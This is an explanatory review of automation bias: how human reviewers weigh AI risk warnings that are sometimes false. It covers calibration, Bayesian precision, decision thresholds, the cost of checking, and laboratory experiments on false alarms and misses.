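# Automation bias and AI risk warnings: how people judge warnings that are sometimes false

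## What counts as an AI risk warning, and what it means to trust one well

An AI risk warning is a statement by an AI system that a particular case, such as a scan, a patient, a piece of software, a person or the conduct of another AI, may be dangerous or faulty. The reviewer is the person who receives the warning and decides what to do about it. Reviewers generally know that some warnings are false. Psychologists and engineers studied people in this position in cockpits and process plants long before the present AI systems existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

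Suppose an AI system scans a software company's code overnight, and in the morning a security engineer finds forty reports, each naming a file and a flaw that an attacker could use. Some of the reported flaws do not exist, but those reports look much like the reports of real flaws. A proper check takes an hour, so the engineer can manage perhaps eight a day, and more reports will arrive tomorrow. The engineer must judge the rest from the report itself, a quick look at the file, and their existing opinion of the system. Thousands of other files have no report, which may or may not mean that they are sound.

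### Four outcomes and two errors

Each file either has a flaw or doesn't, and the system either warns about the file or doesn't. This gives four possible outcomes, and in two of them the reviewer can go wrong by following the system.

| | The case has the problem | The case is sound |
|---|---|---|
| **The system warns** | True warning | False warning (acting on it is a commission error) |
| **The system does not warn** | Missed problem (overlooking it because no warning came is an omission error) | Correct silence |

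An engineer who rewrites sound code because of a false warning makes a commission error, and one who leaves flawed code alone because no warning came makes an omission error. Neither term covers the mistake of dismissing a true warning.

Four rates summarize a system's results in the table. The base rate is the share of all cases that have the problem. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the system warns about, and the false-alarm rate is the share of cases without the problem that it warns about. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of warnings that are true. The engineer with forty reports needs to know the precision but cannot work it out from the sensitivity alone, because the same system has lower precision where the problem is rarer.

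### Compliance, reliance on silence, and trust

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) separates two habits, compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when the system gives a warning. Reliance, or more exactly reliance on silence, means assuming that all is well when it gives none. An anxious engineer might fix everything the system reports and still read through the unreported files, which is high compliance with hardly any reliance on silence.

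The distinction is useful because a different kind of machine error weakens each habit. The review *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) reports that people who see a system miss problems start monitoring for themselves, while people who see many false alarms spend time verifying each one before they respond. A weaker or slower response after many false warnings is called the cry-wolf effect.

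Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while compliance and reliance on silence are behaviours. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. In their model, beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour unless circumstances such as workload or lack of time prevent it.

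People do not always act in line with the trust they report. Drnec and colleagues describe operators who reported high trust in an automatic controller but then ran the process by hand, and others who reported low trust but relied on a poor system when they were busy. People may also comply for reasons that have little to do with the machine. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable at predicting behaviour but still preferred to use them because this lowered the professional risk of the decision.

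A trust score therefore cannot show whether somebody handles warnings well. Raees and Papangelis (2026) start from this point in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of 22 experiments. They judge reliance by whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By that standard, someone who accepts all of an accurate system's advice may get good results but is not relying on it appropriately, because they would have accepted the errors too.

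### Automation bias, discounting and calibration

Automation bias is the habit of giving a machine's output too much weight relative to other available evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes it as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The other evidence is essential to the definition. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction. This is automation bias if the flight instruments visibly contradict the instruction. If nothing in the cockpit contradicts it, the pilot has made the same mistake, but it doesn't count as automation bias.

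They add that the contrary evidence must be within practical reach of someone with the right expertise, and they exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. This is hard to apply when warnings arrive in queues. If the engineer accepts a false report after a two-minute look, they could have read the line of code that contradicted it, but they also had thirty-nine other reports to review. Dividing responsibility for the error between the engineer and whoever set the workload depends partly on a judgement about what one can fairly ask of a person in that job.

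Experimenters avoid the difficulty by making the contrary evidence easy to see. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants showed automation bias if they followed a wrong AI recommendation on an easy item. A wrong answer on a hard item would be weaker evidence of bias, since the participant might have got it wrong without the AI.

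Alberdi et al. (2009) raise a related worry that the word "over-reliance" assumes a cause for the behavior it describes. If that assumption is wrong, it leads to the wrong remedy, such as extra training that doesn't address the real cause. An engineer who misses a flaw in a file the system didn't flag may have taken the lack of a warning to mean the file was safe, or may have missed the flaw for reasons unrelated to the system. Only a comparison with engineers who work without the system can separate the two explanations.

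Discounting is the opposite failure, in which people give a warning less weight than it deserves. Psychologists call a general tendency to do this with machines "algorithm aversion". Jovchevski and colleagues note that the research on it documents people who avoid or override an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it demonstrably does better than human judgement. One person can show both tendencies, accepting a false warning and dismissing a true one on the same day.

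Trust calibration is the match between how far people follow a system and how often it is right. Lee and See call trust above the system's capability overtrust, and trust below it distrust. A person can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated case by case. Suppose that 80 of every 100 reports are true and the engineer acts on 80 of every 100, which is a perfect match overall. If the engineer can't tell which reports are true, about 64 of those 80 will be true and 16 false, and the 20 ignored reports will include about 16 real flaws. That makes about 32 wrong decisions in 100, compared with 20 if the engineer had acted on every report.

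Lee and See name two further things that are missing here, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the system, or a particular moment, rather than the system as a whole. An engineer who has learned that the reports about missing input checks are nearly always right, and the ones about timing faults mostly wrong, has specific trust and can do better than someone who accepts every kind of report at the same rate.

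Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, measured calibration at both levels. They showed each of 418 people in the United Kingdom fifteen AI assessments of skin lesions, some of them wrong, and compared the participants' ratings with how the AI had performed on those cases. Calibration did not steadily improve over the fifteen cases. Participants also had trouble distinguishing between their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, which is a reason for caution about any study that relies on a single such rating.

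All of this assumes that somebody eventually finds out which warnings were true. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that researchers have applied calibration to decisions where no such answer exists, or where the goals are unsettled. The objection is stronger for some warnings than for others. A biopsy can show whether a marked lump was cancer, but a warning that a parent may harm a child is harder to check, because if the authorities remove the child, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise.

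### Notices about an AI, and placebo warnings

An AI risk warning comes from an AI and concerns one case. A notice such as "This tool can make mistakes" is a different kind of warning, because it concerns the AI itself and is the same for every case. It may make a reviewer more careful in general, but it cannot by itself help the reviewer decide which of forty reports to doubt.

A more detailed notice might do somewhat better. Ventura and colleagues gave each participant one of five introductions to the skin-lesion system. One disclosed that small changes to a photograph, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly alter the AI's output even though the lesion was the same. Only this disclosure reliably affected calibration, and it did so in the case-by-case ratings but not in the general trust questionnaire. The batch of fifteen cases a participant happened to see accounted for considerably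 more of the variation than the introduction did.

Experimenters have two main tools for studying how people handle false warnings. A planted error is a false warning or false all-clear that they deliberately place among correct ones to test whether people can spot it. A placebo warning carries no information about the case because they assign it without regard to the facts, for instance by tossing a coin.

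Placebo warnings are useful because real warnings come with real evidence. If an engineer is more suspicious of reported files than unreported ones, the cause may be the report or the flaws themselves, which the engineer can also see. Assigning warnings at random makes files with and without them alike on average, so any difference in how people treat the two groups comes from the presence of the warning. A participant who is swayed by the warning may still be acting reasonably, because the experimenter knows it deserves no weight but the participant may have good reason to think it comes from a working system.

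An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, comes close to a placebo design. Participants in a trust game judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate, and some then received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Among those who had judged the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those whom the supposed AI encouraged to do so. The expert label had no significant effect. The result shows that the AI label influenced participants, but because the advice was reassuring, it does not show that the label would have as much influence on a warning.

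### Where the ideas come from

In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) observed that engineers automate a process because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task", for two reasons. Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, and they stop monitoring a system closely once it has worked acceptably for a long time. And if the machine decides faster and on more factors than a person can, the person cannot follow its decisions as it makes them.

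In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley classified the problems in how people use automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting it. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the people who must do the rest of it. Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse largely to false alarms, which often arise because designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is.

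The distinction between omission and commission errors comes from a group around Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who were using it by 1998 in a study of pilots. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computerized monitoring aid. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment of this design with 80 students. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Over 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on six others. The students knew that the aid could err and that their gauges and map were always right.

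Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six false directives, although the correct reading was on the screen. They underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% on average when it was 94%, so blind faith does not explain these errors very well. Over all 100 events, the aided group responded correctly 88.67 times and the unaided group 83.68 times, which shows that a system can improve the total and still cause errors that would not have happened without it.

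In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka added the word "Verify" to the aid's directives for half the students. This amounts to a notice about the aid on every message, but it changed neither commission nor omission errors. Teaching students about both errors beforehand reduced the number of false directives they followed from 3.84 of six under the ordinary training to 2.59, but did not change omission errors.

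In 2004, Lee and See brought together the problems of trusting automation too much and trusting it too little. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. In another, paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See proposed that designers aim for appropriate reliance, which sometimes requires less trust.

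### The dispute over what is wrong with automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues think automation bias is bad for more reasons than the mistakes it causes, and they begin by dividing it into two kinds. In weak automation bias, a person follows the machine without looking at the evidence against it, like the engineer who never opens the file. In strong automation bias, the person looks at that evidence and follows the machine anyway, like the engineer who opens the file, sees that the code is sound and marks it as unsafe because the system is usually right.

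They treat the weak form as negligence. They raise two objections to the strong form, one of which is that it undermines the reviewer's autonomy, because someone who believes the code is sound but acts as if it were not is acting against their own belief. They concede that this does not cover a reviewer who is unsure and sincerely trusts the machine more. For that reviewer, they argue instead that a person who keeps deferring as the machine's errors pile up is no longer exercising the ability to revise beliefs.

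Their other charge concerns duty. Institutions keep a person in high-stakes decisions so that someone will weigh the reasons in the case at hand. A person whose whole justification is "the system is generally reliable" has given no reason specific to this patient or this target, which defeats the purpose of having a person there.

Deferring to a better judge is often rational. Jovchevski and colleagues accept this where a system clearly outperforms people on a task that people cannot check, but they deny that low confidence generally excuses deference. In their example, a loan officer judges an applicant creditworthy, without much confidence, and then gives way to an AI's high-risk label, despite knowing that the AI's training data contained too few people with irregular incomes like this applicant's. Deferring looks like a mistake there because the officer has a specific reason to doubt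 the warning, but many reviewers have no such reason.

They also hold that we diagnose overtrust from results, not from how confident the person felt. That is fair only over many decisions, since even a perfectly calibrated reviewer will sometimes give up a correct judgement for a wrong one. In an experiment they cite, by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), 28 pathology experts made 560 AI-assisted estimates of tumour cells and dropped their own assessment for the AI's 67 times. The change improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct one with an error in 38. By that count, the experts would have done slightly better to keep their own judgement, though with numbers this small the result could easily have gone the other way.

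## How far a fallible warning should move a reviewer

To judge whether a reviewer's response to a warning is biased, we need to know how much weight the warning deserved. That depends on how rare the problem is, how often the system is wrong, how serious each kind of mistake is, and what other evidence the reviewer has.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose the security engineer's system scans 1,000 files, and 20 of them have a flaw. The system has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so it warns about 18 of the 20 flawed files and 98 of the 980 files without flaws. Only 18 of its 116 warnings are correct, a precision of about 15.5%. It gives no warning for the other 884 files, two of which are flawed, so a file without a warning has about a 0.2% chance of being flawed.

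The same calculation works for any system. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The top of the fraction is the share of all cases that get a true warning, and the bottom is the share that get any warning. The fraction applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in.

The system is right about 900 of the 1,000 files, yet more than five in six of its warnings are false. Sound files outnumber flawed ones by 49 to 1, so flagging a tenth of the sound files produces far more warnings than flagging nine tenths of the flawed ones. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) likewise argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that car collisions are so rare that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate will give mostly false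 warnings. For half of the engineer's warnings to be true at the same sensitivity, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8%. If 200 of the 1,000 files were flawed instead, 69% of the warnings would be true with no improvement to the system.

The base rate can also depend on the people who receive the warnings. Meyer and Bitan (2002) point out in *Why better operators receive worse warnings* that operators who control a process well prevent many of the events that should trigger a warning, which lowers the value of the warnings they get. If the company's programmers caught half their flaws before the scan, ten flawed files would remain and precision would drop to about 8%. A skilled team may therefore have better reason than a careless one to ignore the same system.

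### When acting pays

A probability of 15.5% doesn't settle what to do. Let c be the cost of needless action, here rewriting sound code, and m the cost of a miss, here leaving a flaw in place. If the probability of a flaw is p, acting wastes (1 − p) × c on average and ignoring the warning loses p × m. Acting is cheaper when

p > c / (c + m)

Doctors know this as the Pauker–Kassirer threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. B corresponds to m and H to c. We can also use the formula to work out, from the threshold someone acts on, how bad they think a miss is compared with acting unnecessarily. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate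 cancer were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

If a missed flaw is 20 times as bad as a needless rewrite, the engineer's threshold is 4.8% and every warning is worth acting on. Counting a needless rewrite as one unit of harm, acting on all 116 warnings does 138 units, 98 from needless rewrites and 40 from the two flaws the system missed, while ignoring them all does 400. If a miss is only three times as bad, the threshold is 25%. Acting on every warning then does 104 units of harm and ignoring them does 60, so the engineer would do better to switch the system off. The two choices do equal harm when a miss is about 5.4 times as bad as a needless rewrite.

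A high override rate therefore does not by itself show discounting, and some of the cry-wolf effect in laboratory studies may be a sensible response to poor alarms. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 drug alerts in a Seoul emergency department, of which physicians overrode 92.9%. A panel of clinicians reviewed the patients' records and judged only 7.3% of the alerts appropriate for the patient, but 92.4% of the physicians' responses appropriate. The researchers chose types of alert that physicians often overrode, so the figures do not describe drug alerts in general. The alerts also came from fixed rules rather than AI.

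A hospital's override rate alone doesn't show whether the overrides were appropriate. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs and kidney function, a lower rate than in Seoul. But reviewers examined 289 of those overrides and judged only 29.4% appropriate.

When nothing distinguishes one warning from another, the best policy is to act on all of them or none. The engineer in the earlier example instead acted on 80 of every 100 reports when 80 were true. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) calls this probability matching. A reviewer who did the same here would act on 18 of the 116 warnings, chosen more or less at random. That would cost about 359c if a miss costs 20c, and about 67c if a miss costs 3c. In each case, the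 better of the two all-or-none policies would cost less.

Djulbegovic and colleagues stress that the threshold treats the probability of the disease and the value of the outcomes as separate quantities, which they are not when the "disease" is the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot. In that case, the doctor should treat if the risk of the event without treatment exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the share of events that treatment prevents. If a drug prevents half of all second clots and does as much harm as a 2% risk of one, the threshold is 4%. Warnings that a patient may deteriorate are often about events that treatment should prevent. The threshold also depends on who bears the consequences of a mistake. A judge who expects blame for releasing someone dangerous, but none for detaining someone harmless, has a lower personal threshold for detention than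 the public might want.

### Adding the reviewer's own evidence

Reviewers can usually see some of the evidence themselves, and odds make it easy to combine what they see with the warning. Before the scan, the odds that a given file is flawed are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A warning is nine times as likely for a flawed file as for a sound one (90% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds by nine. The new odds are 9 to 49, which is the 15.5% probability calculated earlier.

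The engineer then opens the file and sees signs that are four times as likely if the flaw is real as if it isn't. The odds become 36 to 49, a probability of about 42%. If the signs instead favor there being no flaw by the same factor, the odds become 9 to 196, or about 4.4%. Either result can change the decision. With a threshold of 25%, the warning alone did not justify a rewrite, but the warning and the signs together do. With a threshold of 4.8%, the warning alone did justify one, but the contrary signs bring the probability just below the threshold.

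The absence of a warning is also evidence. Without any system, the same suspicious signs would raise the probability of a flaw from 2% to about 7.5%, and an engineer with a 4.8% threshold would act. If the system has scanned the file and given no warning, the probability is only about 0.9% even with those signs, and the engineer should leave the file alone. Occasionally such a file will be flawed, and the engineer will have made an omission error that they would have avoided without the system, even though they weighed the missing warning correctly.

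A placebo warning, which is assigned by coin toss, should not change a reviewer's estimate of how likely a file is to be flawed. If 20 of 1,000 files are flawed, about 10 flawed files and 490 sound ones will get a warning. About 2% of the files with warnings are then flawed, the same share as among all the files.

Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that the warning and the reviewer's evidence are independent once we know whether the problem is real. Among flawed files, those with a warning must be no more likely to show the signs than those without, and the same must hold among sound files. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this assumption in a fact-checking experiment. The correlation between people's unaided assessments and the AI's was 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones, so the assumption failed, though not by much.

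Suppose the system issued its warning because of an unusual function call, and the engineer opens the file and is alarmed by the same call. The engineer has learned nothing new, so the probability is still 15.5%. Raising it to 42% counts the same evidence twice and, with a 25% threshold for rewriting the code, leads to a needless rewrite. Engineers need to know how much more common the signs they see are among true warnings than among false ones.

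*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who double-count evidence they share with the AI. When the person and the AI draw on mostly different evidence, the person still benefits from the AI. When the overlap is moderate, a sufficiently capable AI helps, but a weak one makes the person's decisions worse even though its signal is informative. When the overlap is high, it is always better to let either the person or the AI decide alone.

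If a reviewer does not know the system's error rates, there is no single correct answer to compare their judgment with. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) makes this point about an experiment in which 377 people in the United States estimated the chance that a person in a photograph was over 21. They could revise their estimate after an "AI Assistant" announced "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21". People moved furthest when the AI contradicted a confident estimate, and less when they had been unsure. Bayes' rule with fixed error rates predicts roughly the opposite, since someone who is nearly certain should move little. About half the participants had been given the AI's error rates and still showed the observed pattern, so not knowing the rates cannot fully explain it.

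Researchers can sometimes detect discounting without making any assumption about independence. People who see an AI's well-calibrated probability can be right as often as the AI by always siding with it. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw a confident AI assessment were right less often than the AI, so they gave its assessment too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own evidence rather than to doubts about the AI.

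### Measuring whether people tell true warnings from false

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well people handle warnings. The table shows four engineers who receive the 116 warnings and leave alone every file without one.

| Engineer | True warnings followed (of 18) | False warnings followed (of 98) | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the AI is right | Accuracy when the AI is wrong | Rate for true minus rate for false |
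|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every warning | 18 | 98 | 90.0% | 100% | 0% | 0 points |
| Ignores every warning | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0 points |
| Mostly tells them apart | 15 | 20 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 78.0% | 63 points |
| Rarely acts | 3 | 8 | 97.5% | 98.3% | 90.0% | 9 points |

The engineer who ignores everything has the highest overall accuracy but finds no flaws. The last two engineers have the same overall accuracy, but one catches 15 flaws and the other catches 3. If a miss costs 20c, mistakes cost 120c for the engineer who catches 15 flaws and 348c for the one who catches 3.

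*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) splits accuracy by whether the AI was right, which separates people's use of good advice from their resistance to bad advice. Someone who starts deferring more will usually become more accurate when the AI is right and less accurate when it is wrong, so their overall accuracy may hardly change. Where problems are rare, a reviewer who never acts can still score well on both measures, because most of the files in both groups are sound.

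The last column avoids this by including only warnings. It is the share of true warnings a person follows minus the share of false warnings they follow. Anyone who responds to all warnings alike scores zero, whether they follow all of them, none of them or a random half. In the hospital Park and colleagues studied, physicians followed 13 of the 28 appropriate alerts (46%) and 8 of the 354 inappropriate ones (2%), so they could evidently tell the two kinds apart to a considerable degree. But they also ignored 15 appropriate alerts, which is hard to see from the 92.4% rate of appropriate responses.

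*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a fuller standard. It compares a real person with an imagined rational decision-maker who follows the AI equally often, but in the best-chosen cases. Discrimination loss is how much worse the real person does than this decision-maker because they fail to tell good advice from bad. Reliance loss is what the imagined decision-maker still loses by following the AI too often or too rarely.

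Appropriate reliance is commonly defined as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. This definition can produce a contradiction. A group that does worse than the AI alone seems to rely on it too little, yet most of the group's losses may come from accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying on it too much. The definition also treats all acceptances of wrong advice alike, whether the evidence was nearly balanced or plainly pointed the other way.

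Benk and Sokol also apply their objection about unsettled goals to Guo and colleagues' method, which needs an agreed value for each outcome. A child-protection office may never agree on how many needless investigations would be as bad as one missed case. It can calculate the difference in following rates without that agreement.

### The cost of checking

Because cross-checking takes time, Manzey and colleagues treat it as a third option alongside complying with an alarm and ignoring it. If a check always reveals the truth, it is worth making when it takes less time than the better of the two unchecked choices would waste on average. When a miss wastes 20c, where c is the time a needless rewrite takes, the better unchecked choice is to act on the warning, which wastes 0.84c on average. If a needless rewrite takes four hours, that is 3.4 hours, so the engineer's one-hour check is worth making.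 If the rewrite takes half an hour, the engineer should do it without checking. That is the best use of the time, even though it looks like weak automation bias from the outside because the engineer never opens the file to see whether the warning is true.

Checks can also be partial. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models checking an AI's work as a search that a person can end at any point. In the main example, finding an existing error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking then saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above about 0.85%, and the best amount of checking grows with the logarithm of that chance.

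Without a warning system, those figures justify spending about four minutes on each of the 1,000 files. With one, they justify spending about 15 minutes on each file with a warning and no time on files without one. The total review time falls from about 72 hours to 28, and the expected number of missed flaws falls from eight or nine to three. These improvements depend partly on skipping the files without warnings.

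Misjudging how often an AI errs wastes time, and underestimating its error rate wastes more than overestimating it. In Lijo's example, someone who thinks an AI errs a tenth as often as it does can save about 12 minutes per task but lose 33.5 minutes overall once missed errors are counted. Someone who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does loses about seven minutes. These figures come from a model that Lijo tested only on AI reviewers.

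*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) analyses a rational person who knows how reliable an AI's advice is and then decides how much more information to gather. If there are only two possible states, such as flawed or sound, the advice never lowers the average quality of the final decision, even when it leads the person to check less. So if people in a yes-or-no experiment decide worse with an AI than without one, rationally saving effort cannot explain it unless they misjudged the AI's reliability.

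The guarantee fails with three states. Chen and colleagues give the example of a treatment that helps severe cases a great deal and low-risk cases a little, but harms a third group of patients. Advice can make a doctor confident enough to skip tests they would otherwise have ordered, even though those tests would have led to better treatment decisions on average. The doctor is still behaving rationally, because the tests no longer seem worth their cost, but the patients do worse.

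## Laboratory experiments with alarms that are sometimes false

Since the 1980s, psychologists have measured how people respond to alarms whose error rates the experimenter controls. Most of these alarms are simple lights or tones that don't involve AI. The participants are still in much the same position as the engineer with forty reports, because some of the alarms are false and they have other work to do.

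### How the experiments work

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments of this kind with 256 students in total. Each student had two tasks of equal priority in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. One was to calculate how much of a chemical to order, and the other was quality control. About six containers of product a minute passed a checking station, where an alarm system showed a red light if it classed the container as faulty and a green light if it did not. The student had five seconds to send each container back for rework or let it pass.

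For every student, the alarm caught 80% of the faulty containers and also flagged 40% of the good ones. The base rate of faulty containers varied between groups from about 5% to about 82%, and this alone moved the alarm's precision from 10% to 90%. Students practiced with their alarm for 100 trials, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then saw a table of its actual successes and errors. Other researchers change the alarm itself, for example by using one that misses faults but never gives a false alarm.

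The experimenter assigns students to groups at random, so a reliable difference between groups comes from whatever the experimenter varied. Testing five levels of precision also helps to locate the point at which behaviour changes.

These experiments sacrifice some realism. Even in the group with the fewest faults, one container in twenty was faulty, and participants faced a new decision every ten seconds. They lost two points for either a missed fault or a needless rework, so the threshold for acting was a 50% chance of a fault. The engineer's threshold would be far lower if a missed flaw were 20 times as bad as a needless rewrite. Students could earn a bonus of at most €8 in the first experiment and €15 in the second. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) concede that real operators have much more training than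 student volunteers, but expect the basic mechanisms to be similar. If they are right, the direction of an effect should apply to real work better than the exact percentages.

### The cry-wolf effect and probability matching

The classic experiments on the cry-wolf effect appear in *Cry Wolf* (1984), a book by the psychologist Breznitz. Participants received three successive warnings of an electric shock and had three minutes to protect themselves. Breznitz studied their fear and their protective behaviour. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began, so in a later experiment Breznitz used the instructions to control when participants decided whether to protect themselves. Other experiments varied the probability of the threat, or tested whether explaining the cause of a false alarm would restore the warnings' credibility.

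Later researchers studied more ordinary alarms and looked for how often alarms must be true for people to keep responding promptly. In a 1995 study by Getty and others, which Manzey and colleagues summarize, people mostly responded at once when at least 39% of alarms were true, but were clearly slower when only 25% were.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 undergraduates did a demanding manual task while alarms went off. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all the alarms or none, which can be better when true and false alarms look alike.

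Manzey and colleagues found much less matching. In their first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, students responded on average to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to nearly all when 70% or 90% were true. Individual students differed widely when fewer of the alarms were true, although the averages there look like matching. In the three groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, 16 students ignored at least nine alarms in ten, three responded to nearly all, and 16 fell in between. These last 16 tended to respond more often than matching predicts, for instance to 66% of alarms when 50% were true.

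Whether people can check an alarm may explain some of the disagreement. Manzey and colleagues cite a later review by Bliss of several such experiments. Up to 52% of people responded to every alarm or to none when they could not check, but no more than 12% did so when they could.

The students who ignored mostly false alarms in the first experiment were right to, because doing so earned them the most points on the alarm task and left more time for the arithmetic. They showed a cry-wolf effect without discounting, since the alarms deserved no more weight than the students gave them.

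In the second experiment, 80 new students could open a display that revealed whether a container was really faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked most of them, and nobody ignored nearly all. They made the right decision on 98% of alarms at a precision of 10%, but on only 82% at a precision of 70%, where they more often complied without checking. However, students in the three groups with the lowest precision got less arithmetic done, completing about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

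Students had a 10% chance of error if, without checking, they followed an alarm that was 90% likely to be true or ignored one that was 90% likely to be false. Either error lost them two points. They generally accepted the risk of a needless rework, but took eight seconds to check when they faced the same risk of missing a fault. They may have already held the common belief that missing a fault is worse.

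Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference, but adding a third task brought back the cry-wolf effect. The 12 students with the least precise alarm now ignored most alarms, and three of them ignored more than 90%. Students whose alarm had a precision of 70% complied with most alarms without checking. An engineer with forty reports and time to check eight is more like these busy students than those in the second experiment.

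### What false alarms and misses each do

Meyer distinguished compliance with alarms from reliance on their silence, and predicted that false alarms mainly lower compliance while misses mainly lower reliance. *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) tested half of this prediction by using alarms that never gave a false warning. In a flight simulator, 65 students had to steer, manage fuel and watch engine gauges for failures. One group had no alarm, and the other four had an alarm that missed between one and five of every sixteen failures.

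An eye tracker recorded where the students looked. Those with the worst alarm spent more time looking at the gauges as the session went on, but only while the alarm was silent. During alarms, students in every group spent less time looking at the gauges as the session went on. This is close to what Meyer predicted, but the separation between silent periods and alarms was not complete, because the better alarms also led students to look more at the steering task during an alarm.

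Manzey and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In the first experiment, students took no action after nearly all green lights in the three groups where at least 86% of green lights were correct, even though the precision of the red lights ranged from 10% to 50%. This is weak evidence because changing the base rate changed the accuracy of both lights at once. When students could check, they were surprisingly sensitive to misses. When the accuracy of green lights fell from 98% to 93%, the share they checked rose from almost none to about 40%. With the third task added, that share rose only to about 9%.

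Dixon, Wickens and McCarley challenged the prediction in 2007 with evidence that false alarms lower reliance on silence as well as compliance. One plausible reason is that people who see many false alarms decide the whole system is poor and start watching for themselves. Drnec and colleagues describe a later study by Meyer and colleagues in which precision strongly affected reliance on silence when precision was below 75%.

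False alarms may also seem more harmful than misses because people notice them more. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, notes that most experiments finding false alarms worse used difficult detection tasks. In such tasks a person can easily overlook a miss. When Madhavan and others compared easy misses with easy false alarms in 2006, the two had similar effects on trust. The engineer who checks reports will discover many of the false ones, but may not learn about a missed flaw until somebody exploits it. On this account, the errors people notice would reduce trust the most, even if other errors do more damage.

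### Whether an aid below 70% reliability is worse than none

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon pooled 22 studies of imperfect automation. According to Onnasch and colleagues, Wickens and Dixon found that people and automation together did better as the automation became more reliable, but that below about 70% reliability (95% confidence interval 65% to 75%) people did worse than with no automation. The 70% figure has become a common rule of thumb, and Onnasch and colleagues set the reliability of their weakest alarm just below it.

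| Failures the alarm announced | Failures detected by student and alarm together | Share of unannounced failures that students caught |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 73.2% | 73% |
| 68.75% | 90.7% | 70% |
| 75% | 92.5% | 70% |
| 87.5% | 93.3% | 46% |
| 93.75% | 95.8% | 33% |

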